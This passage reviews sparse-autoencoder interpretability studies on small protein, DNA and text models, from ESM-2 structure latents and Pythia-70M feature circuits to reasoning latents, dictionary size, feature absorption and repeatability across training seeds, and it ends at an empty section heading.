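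Shuffling the active positions also makes the test easy to pass. Latents are often active on several neighbouring amino acids, and a protein's shape changes gradually along its backbone. Shuffling breaks up these clusters of active positions, so two signals that both vary smoothly can look related when they aren't. Some amino acids also favour certain shapes. Proline, for example, often causes a bend, so a latent for proline might pass the test. Latents for single amino acids appear even in a network with shuffled weights.

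The few hundred latents with high scores are more informative. Four latents in layer 4 matched the same InterPro label, for a domain that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. The four were active in different parts of the domain, and the shape classifiers could tell them apart. Setlur and colleagues also tested the classifiers on mostly unannotated proteins from environmental DNA samples. For 376 latents in layer 4, the median PR-AUC on these proteins was still above 0.5. Closely related proteins are less of a concern here than in the InterPLM study because the researchers grouped Swiss-Prot proteins by similarity and took at most one from each group.

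Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement could be circular. The shapes came from AlphaFold, which predicts structure from sequence, so the classifiers mostly compare one model's representations with another model's predictions. They also checked a small set of structures determined by experiment.

Setlur and colleagues then ablated latents in layer 4 and measured the effect on ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. As they removed more of one shape-related latent, the predicted contacts changed steadily. The direction of the change is unclear, because they write in the text that contacts at medium distances along the chain became less likely, but in a figure caption that some of these became more likely. In a larger test with 200 latents and 947 proteins, many ablations changed the relevant measure of contacts more than ablating comparable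 latents did. ESM-2 therefore seems to use some of these latents to predict structure, although the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Descriptions of whole proteins

Gujral, Bafna, Alm and Berger published another study of protein models in *PNAS* in August 2025. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of an autoencoder that expands 480 neurons to about 20,000. A width of 480 matches the 35-million-parameter version of ESM-2, so the model they studied was probably fairly small. The researchers had Claude compare the latents' activity with what is known about each protein, such as its family, function and location in the cell. The latents most often represented protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

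Protein family ranked first, which fits the concern about InterPLM's labels, since recognising a family takes less than understanding what its members do. Lius, in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, reports a broader criticism from James Fraser, a biophysicist not involved in the study. Fraser thinks it is very hard to tell directly what the latents represent, and he worries about using one AI system to interpret another, because the interpreting system may itself need interpreting. Labels written by database curators partly avoid this problem, but they cover only a minority of latents.

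### A model fine-tuned for one property

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a specific task, lets researchers check latents against a measured property. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, fine-tuned ESM-2-8M to predict the temperature at which a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, unfolds. Drug developers want nanobodies that withstand heat. The training set had 522 nanobodies and the test set 147. The rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures was 0.780, compared with 0.695 when the researchers left ESM-2 unchanged and trained only a linear predictor on its final layer. Larger versions of ESM-2, with up to 650 million parameters, did no better.

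They then trained an autoencoder with 10,240 latents on the fine-tuned model's final layer, using 100,000 other nanobody sequences. Roughly 100 latents, or about 1%, were active at a time, which is much sparser than in Setlur and colleagues' autoencoders. A linear predictor using only the latents reached a rank correlation of 0.787, so the autoencoder kept the information about temperature.

In the fine-tuned model, the latents with the largest positive and negative weights in this predictor varied with the measured temperature. The corresponding latents in the original ESM-2 showed no clear relationship with it. The two models have the same architecture, so this difference comes from training rather than capacity.

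Several important latents corresponded to known causes of stability. The one with the largest positive weight was active on a glutamate at one of four positions where nanobodies typically differ from ordinary antibodies. Another was active on a cysteine that forms a disulfide bond essential to the nanobody's structure. However, all nanobodies have nearly the same fold, so researchers can line up their sequences position by position. A latent for one amino acid at one position may contain little more information than a table of the aligned sequences. The weights are also uncertain, because a predictor with 10,240 inputs and only 522 training examples can distribute weight among similar latents in many ways.

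Murakami and colleagues checked some of the latents with physical simulations that estimate how a mutation changes a protein's stability. They simulated nine mutations in three nanobodies and compared the results with the predictor's. The two agreed on whether the mutation was stabilising in eight cases, but often disagreed about the size of the effect. In one nanobody, they simulated replacing each of three neighbouring amino acids with methionine, and the predictor gave the largest benefit at the position where the simulation gave the smallest. The simulation also estimated that one of these mutations would stabilise the nanobody by 8.9 kilocalories per mole, which is hard to believe for a single mutation because the total stability of a typical protein is only about 5 to 15.

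Among the ten latents with the largest positive weights and the ten with the largest negative weights, several were not active on any particular group of amino acids, and the researchers found them difficult to interpret. For the others, measuring the mutated nanobodies' unfolding temperatures in a laboratory would be a better test than the simulations.

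## Sparse autoencoders on small text models

Text models have no counterpart to Swiss-Prot, so researchers rely mainly on ratings, written descriptions of latents, and experiments that change the model. They developed most of these methods on small networks. Conjecture's 2022 trial used small language models, and the two studies that made sparse autoencoders well known in 2023 used a one-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. Researchers hoped from the start to apply sparse autoencoders to large models.

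### A one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a residual stream of width 128 and an MLP block of 512 neurons. A standard layer of that size has only about 200,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained a second copy from a different random start. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP neurons. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups from their analysis.

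Their most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, about 600 times its normal share. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent is inactive on some Arabic, such as the prefix meaning "the", but a different latent is active there.

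No single neuron matches the Arabic latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron with the most similar activity to the latent was active on a mixture of non-English languages.

When the researchers ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that other scripts also use. When they fixed latents at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the latents' descriptions. In the second transformer, they found a latent whose activity correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91. Across all latents, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore not accidents of one training run, though the models could share patterns because they learned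 from the same text.

The researchers chose the Arabic latent partly because Arabic is easy to identify automatically, so the blind ratings are better evidence about typical latents. Latents scored far higher than neurons in these ratings, for which one of the paper's authors rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. Strong activations fitted the descriptions better than weak ones, so a description based only on a latent's strongest examples can make the latent look cleaner than it is.

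In another test, the language model Claude used a description of where a latent was active to predict which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons; chance was 50%. The descriptions were based on the latents' inputs, while the test was about their effects, so this is some evidence that the subject model uses typical latents in the way their descriptions suggest.

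Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comment Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents. However, more than half of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which he couldn't interpret.

A one-layer model is also an unusually easy case. Only the output comes after its MLP block, so each latent's effect on the predictions is close to linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

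### Why small networks may have mixed neurons

The low ratings for neurons seem to conflict with the more recent evidence that most neurons in large models have one main role. Size could explain part of the difference. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input is always one of four equally common types, A, B, C or D, and each type is followed by its own token. Suppose the neuron is on only for A. The network then predicts the next token perfectly for A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is

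$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron, even though only one type is ever present and there is no superposition. The researchers also trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

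A layer with few neurons is more likely to share them in this way than a layer with many. Mixed neurons in a small model are therefore weak evidence of superposition, and a small model's neurons may be harder to interpret than a large one's for reasons other than overlapping directions.

### Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues studied a deeper model, Pythia-70M, which has six layers. For their main comparison, they used dictionaries with only twice as many latents as dimensions. For the auto-interpretability scores, GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activity on ten text fragments. Five were fragments where the latent was highly active, and five were chosen at random.

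They scored 150 latents from each layer and did the same for the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any alternative. By layer 4, the ICA directions scored about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage.

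Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be harder to describe because they depend on more complex patterns, or because they are best explained by their effects on the output, which GPT-4 had no information about. One latent in the last layer, for example, makes closing parentheses more likely. The researchers ablated latents in earlier layers to find which ones activate it. These detect things that often come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. A description based only on the input text could easily miss what these cases have in common.

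The comparison with the model's own dimensions is a weak test, because those dimensions were no more interpretable than random directions. ICA is a better one, and the latents clearly beat it only in the earlier layers. The scores were also modest. The first five latents listed for one layer averaged 0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Using only random fragments lowered the scores substantially, although the latents still did better than the alternatives.

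The reconstructions also lost information the model needed. Replacing the activations in layer 2 with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is a large loss. In the MLP blocks, so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could end up with fewer usable latents than neurons.

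A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same model. Their reconstructions of the residual stream raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. This multiplies perplexity by about 1.3 to 1.8, compared with a factor of 1.6 for the increase from 25 to 40.

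### Finding the latents behind a behaviour

Marks and colleagues used their autoencoders to find which latents Pythia-70M relies on for a particular task. They trained one for the token embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, for a total of 19 autoencoders and about 620,000 latents. The main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers".

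The method compares two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a latent's effect directly, the researchers would patch its activation $a$ on the first sentence with its value on the second and see how much $m$ changes. Doing this for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

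$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{first}})$$

Suppose a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect of switching the latent off is −0.4 × (0 − 2) = 0.8, so doing this should make "are" more likely relative to "is". A single gradient underestimated some effects in the earliest layers, so they combined gradients from ten points between the two values.

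Each circuit consisted of the latents with the largest estimated effects, with everything else set to its average value. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains, from 0 when everything is averaged to 1 for the whole model. The best circuits kept most of the performance with fewer than 100 nodes, each a latent at one position in the sentence. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to keep half of it.

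This comparison favours the latents in two ways. First, a circuit can include error terms, which contain whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Each error term counts as one node, even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. When the researchers removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. Second, their "neurons" were coordinates of each component's output, not hidden units of the MLP block. The InterPLM comparison has the same problem.

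Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. Using the hidden units made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and latents no longer had an advantage over neurons. They didn't test Pythia-70M, where neurons may be less selective, so some of the latents' advantage in small models could be real. But the ratio of 1,500 to 100 probably exaggerates it.

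The circuits that people can read also explain less than the headline result suggests. To keep the number of latents manageable, Marks and colleagues hand-labelled a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, and later ones make the matching verb form more likely. This account is sensible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

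### The biased classifier

Marks and colleagues then tested whether people could use the latents to correct a mistake. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

The circuit behind the classifier had 67 latents. The researchers read examples for each one, judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, and ablated them. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels 50% of the time. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

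| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This experiment is the strongest evidence that latents in a small text model are useful. The researchers chose which latents to remove using only their descriptions and no balanced data, and the classifier changed as they expected. After retraining, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the relevant ones. Even when they used the balanced data to choose the 55 neurons with the greatest effect on gender, the result was much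 worse. The neurons were again mostly output coordinates, so hidden units might have done better.

But the task didn't require very abstract latents. Many latents in the circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names. The test shows that Pythia-70M represents these words separately from words about nursing or academia. This separation is useful for removing a bias, but it is not a sophisticated concept of gender.

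Volunteers from an online community of AI safety researchers rated how interpretable neurons and latents were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random latents 53. The most important latents for agreement averaged 62, and those for the biographies 82. The latents that matter for a chosen task can be much easier to understand than typical ones, so successful case studies probably make the whole dictionary look more interpretable than it is.

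### What kinds of latents appear

Small text models have latents for much more than single words. The examples below come from the one-layer transformer and Pythia-70M.

| Kind | Example | Subject model |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Periods | Pythia-70M |
| Token in context | "The" in mathematical writing | One-layer |
| Specific phrase | Predicting "19" in "COVID-19" | One-layer |
| Type of text | Hebrew, HTML, DNA sequences | One-layer |
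| Topic | Nursing, legal terms | Pythia-70M |
| Grammar | Start of a relative clause | Pythia-70M |
| Rule for a sequence | Next number or letter in a list | Pythia-70M |

Many latents combine a token with its context. Pythia-70M has different latents for the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't", and one of the larger dictionaries for the one-layer model has over a hundred latents that are active mainly on "the". It is unclear whether the model itself makes all these distinctions. As with the arrangements of discs in Othello, the autoencoder may have created the combinations because this keeps fewer latents active.

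Bricken and colleagues think at least some of the combinations are real because they help prediction. A model that represented "the" and physics separately could only add their effects, raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A combined feature can specifically raise the probability of nouns that follow "the" in physics. Their evidence is that finer latents also have more specific effects. A latent for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while a general one for mathematical writing raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem".

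Other latents are surprisingly narrow for such a small network. One is active on abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and several together seem to reproduce a standard sentence from software licences. The latent for DNA is active on long strings of A, C, G and T, and on the "5'-" that often introduces one. It detects a type of text and helps predict more letters of DNA, but nothing suggests that the model has learned any biology.

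The most abstract examples come from Pythia-70M. Some of its latents help continue lists of many different numbers and letters, while others do this only for a specific token, such as "3". The latents for relative clauses are similarly general, because they depend on a word's role in a sentence and not just on the word itself. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found latents for places such as Australia and Canada, but nothing clearly like the emotion neurons reported by other researchers in larger models of images and text. Pythia-70M's greater depth may explain why it has more abstract latents, but the two studies also looked for different things.

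### Latents for reasoning

More recent studies have looked for an even more abstract kind of latent, one for reasoning. Some used small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models are small in a different sense, since the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as ESM-2-8M.

*Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, an exploratory online post, examines the most active latents in three layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained to imitate a much larger reasoning model, as it works through 32 school mathematics problems. Three latents in layer 10 were strongly active on tokens that the model often uses while reasoning. They were among the most active latents in 28, 14 and 10 of the runs. Another latent was among the most active in all 32 runs, but the tokens that activated it had no obvious connection. The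 post reports no statistical tests, and the model's working is full of words such as "hmm", "okay" and "alright", so a latent that seems to detect reasoning could be detecting only such words.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) covers models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to find latents that belong to the reasoning model but not to the model it was made from. Some were active when the model questioned its working, often with the word "wait", and others when it checked an answer. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) describes a similar search in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. It compared latent activity on mathematics problems in two formats, one of which asks for explicit reasoning. The weakness of all such comparisons is that text with reasoning also uses different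 words.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why autoencoders might favour those words. Suppose an activation vector during reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed direction for a word such as "wait", and the other represents the reasoning itself, which varies from case to case and is spread over many directions. Even if the dictionary has a latent for each of these directions, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ reduces each activation by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it is smaller than that.

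Suppose a word has strength 1 and a reasoning part has the same typical total strength, spread over 100 directions, so each direction has a typical strength of only 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the word's latent keeps an activation of 0.8. Only about five of the 100 other latents stay active, and together they preserve about 1% of the reasoning part's squared length. The autoencoder therefore keeps the word but loses almost all of the reasoning part, although both were equally strong. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the subject model.

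Ma and colleagues then tested latents in six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, running 22 tests with different combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each test, they chose the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, including those with only small effects. In the three main models, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect.

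They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining latents. It proposed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that it should not. After up to ten rounds, it classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

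The researchers also amplified three of the top latents in the 12-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on competition mathematics stayed the same for one latent and fell for the other two, and accuracy on difficult science questions fell for all three. They don't consider this strong evidence either way, because a latent for a word can change a model's answers without representing any reasoning.

Under their strict standard, a latent must be active on reasoning however it is worded and inactive on text that merely sounds like reasoning. A latent that detects one kind of step, such as checking an answer, would probably fail if rewording removed that step. The results also don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many latents or represented in a non-linear way. But they do show that a difference in activity between reasoning and ordinary text is not enough to label a latent, and the studies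 of smaller reasoning models relied mainly on such differences.

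## How dictionary size and repeated training change what is found

Every result so far depends partly on choices unrelated to the subject model, such as the number of latents and the autoencoder's random initial weights. These choices affect both how many latents a researcher finds and which ones. If latents corresponded one to one with the model's features, the choices would matter little once the dictionary was large enough.

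### New latents, splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can contain latents that have no counterpart in a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a text model with 124 million parameters. The 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure". In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up of the same work, Bussmann and Leask report that its closest match in the 768-latent dictionary was a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary, but only 0.29 higher for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some information about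 this phrase.

A larger dictionary can also split one latent into several narrower ones. In GPT-2, the 768-latent dictionary had a single latent for days of the week, while the 49,152-latent dictionary had latents for individual days. The general latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions.

A small calculation shows why training favours the split. Suppose each day's activation vector is the sum of a part of length 1 shared by all days and a perpendicular part of length 0.5 specific to that day. A single weekday latent can rebuild only the shared part, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 out of a total of 1.25. Seven latents, one per day, can remove this error, and only one needs to be active at a time.

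Absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when a general latent stays off wherever a more specific one is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from work by Chanin and colleagues, in which a latent for words starting with L can be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own latent.

Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are features with perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1 in the word "lion". Two latents that matched these features would both be active on the word, with a total activation of 2. Training can instead point the lion latent halfway between the two directions. That latent alone can then reconstruct the whole vector, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the L1 penalty is 29% lower.

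The general latent now detects words that start with L, except "lion". If latents for common words absorb 40% of the occurrences of these words, the general latent's recall falls to 0.6 and its F1 to 0.75, even with perfect precision and no change in the subject model. Absorption could also partly explain the uneven recall of HyenaDNA's cytosine latents.

### Canonical units and stitching

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a list of latents that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they developed stitching, which adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined reconstruction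 includes it twice.

Bussmann and Leask added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary separately. They also measured how similar each latent's direction was to its closest match.

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine similarity above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Leask and colleagues classified the 657 latents in the first row as new and the other 879 as repeating known information. Adding all 657 together reduced the error by almost 10%. The boundary isn't sharp, since about a third of the latents in the second row also reduced the error, and the researchers call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary. They got similar results on Pythia-410M. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, they could separate the two kinds of latent only after lowering the threshold to 0.4.

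Reconstruction was still improving at the largest dictionary size, 128 times the layer's width, so even that dictionary was incomplete. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the squared error by 18%, and doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 still reduced the error by 6%.

Larger dictionaries are also more likely to have latents that combine several features, like the chess latents for two pieces at once. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape using two active latents, while a dictionary with nine can have one latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

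Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown misses something in many latents.

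A small dictionary therefore leaves things out, and a large one contains more combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They tested how well a single latent could detect labelled concepts in eight datasets, and the effect of dictionary size varied across them.

### Larger dictionaries for a protein model

Dictionary size has a similar effect in protein models. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. They called a latent family-specific if its activity could identify the members of one protein family with an F1 above 0.7. One such latent was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. Other latents were general, such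 as one for stretches of protein with no fixed shape.

Adams and colleagues found more family-specific latents when they enlarged the dictionary and when they allowed fewer latents to be active at once. The mix of activation patterns, such as how many latents are active on single amino acids and how many on whole domains, stayed largely the same, although they had expected a larger dictionary to change it.

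They counted latents rather than families, so the increase could mean that the larger dictionaries covered more families or that they had more latents for the same ones. Some splitting seems likely, because the autoencoders had several latents for helices, including one for the start of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein. Either way, the number of family-specific latents depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Their test for family specificity was stricter than Simon and Zou's random division of proteins, because they first grouped similar sequences. They studied only one size of ESM-2, so it is unknown whether the 8-million-parameter version would show the same trend.

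### When the dictionary is larger than the model

An autoencoder with $n$ latents on a layer of width $d$ has $2nd$ weights, not counting biases. For HyenaDNA-small-32k, this is 2 × 256 × 8,192, or about 4.2 million, which is more than the model's own 3.3 million parameters. The six autoencoders that Simon and Zou trained on ESM-2-8M have about 39 million weights in total, nearly five times as many as the model. The table compares single autoencoders, including one that Paulo and Belrose trained on the text model Llama 3 8B.

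| Subject model | Layers | Latents | Weights in one autoencoder | As a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA-small-32k | 4 | 8,192 | 4.2 million | 127% |
| ESM-2-8M | 6 | 10,240 | 6.6 million | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 131,072 | 1.07 billion | 13% |

All three autoencoders have an expansion factor of 32. Each has $64d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the model's width, and a standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$, so the autoencoder is about five times as large as the layer it is trained on, whatever the width. The small models have few layers, so an autoencoder is larger relative to all their layers combined than it would be in a deeper model.

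A dictionary this large is still unlikely to memorise individual activation vectors. Simon and Zou used 5 million proteins. If these average 300 amino acids, they provide about 1.5 billion vectors, far too many for 6.6 million weights to store.

A more realistic concern is that the dictionary learns patterns in the data that the subject model passes along but doesn't use. This is a particular risk for DNA and protein models because their alphabets are small. DNA has only 4,096 possible six-letter strings, so a dictionary with 8,192 latents could give each one its own latent. The 20 common amino acids form 8,000 possible strings of three, fewer than the 10,240 latents in each of Simon and Zou's dictionaries. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a dictionary of either size couldn't give each token its own latent, let alone each short phrase.

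The encoder's simplicity limits this risk. A latent can't perform several steps of computation by itself, so the pattern must already be easy to read from the layer. But Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers showed that a pattern can be easy to read even if the model doesn't use it.

Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights shows that a large dictionary alone isn't enough to produce latents for Swiss-Prot concepts. The HyenaDNA motifs are more open to doubt because they lack such a control, and short strings are what a large dictionary could most easily pick up from the data. Guan and colleagues could check this by training a much smaller dictionary, for example with 512 latents. If it still had a latent for one of their motifs, the match would be less likely to be a chance result of having thousands of latents.

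### Training the same autoencoder again

Even with a fixed dictionary size, two training runs can give different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

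Only 42% of the latents were shared. Few of these can be chance matches, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. The threshold would also work on narrower layers, such as HyenaDNA's with 256 dimensions, where the best match among 8,192 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.27.

Many of the latents that weren't shared between runs still had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and an unrelated description.

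Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion of shared latents fell when they increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. It was only 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,072 latents. They conclude that smaller models tend to have more shared latents. But they kept the expansion factor roughly constant when comparing models, so the larger models also had larger dictionaries, and the lower overlap could come from model size or dictionary size.

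The type of autoencoder also affects how repeatable the latents are. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, but they used an L1 penalty and compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. The original autoencoders for HyenaDNA and ESM-2-8M used an L1 penalty, so their latents may be more repeatable than the 42% figure suggests.

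### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

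In their comparison of autoencoder types on this layer, 52% of the TopK latents were stable and 10% were unstable. With an L1 penalty and about the same number of active latents, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the variance explained fell from 89% to 83%.

Dictionary size had no consistent effect. The table gives the share of unstable latents for some of the TopK autoencoders.

| Subject model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
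|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Gemma, the largest model, generally had the fewest unstable latents, which seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose's conclusion about model size. But Gemma is three times as wide as the other two, so the same number of latents gives it a much smaller expansion factor. Neither study isolates the effect of model size.

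Unstable latents had less influence on the model than stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

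But unstable latents weren't just noise, because as a group they occupied fewer dimensions than stable latents, and these dimensions were much the same from run to run. To see how this can happen, suppose a model represents something as a point in a plane, and one autoencoder covers the plane with three latents whose directions are at 0°, 120° and 240°. Another run might learn latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe every point in the plane, but each latent is 60° from its closest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the latents would match, although both dictionaries span the same plane.

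Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 planted features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane can therefore cause instability, though they acknowledge that unstable latents in real models may have other causes. When a shared plane is the cause, a researcher should report the plane as the finding and treat the individual latents as one of many ways to describe it.

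Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the most repeatable latents of several runs. After brief further training, the new dictionaries explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. All the subject models in these repeat-training studies have more than 100 million parameters, so the results may not apply to models with a few million. Testing this would take little compute, because ten autoencoders for HyenaDNA would have 42 million weights in total, fewer than a single autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose trained for Pythia-160M.

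A latent can recur across runs without the subject model having learned it, because every run uses the same activations. Few latents recurred in GPT-2 with random weights, so recurrence is some evidence that training shaped the activations. But DNA has only four letters, so latents for single letters would probably recur even in a DNA model that had learned nothing.

### How much data the autoencoder needs

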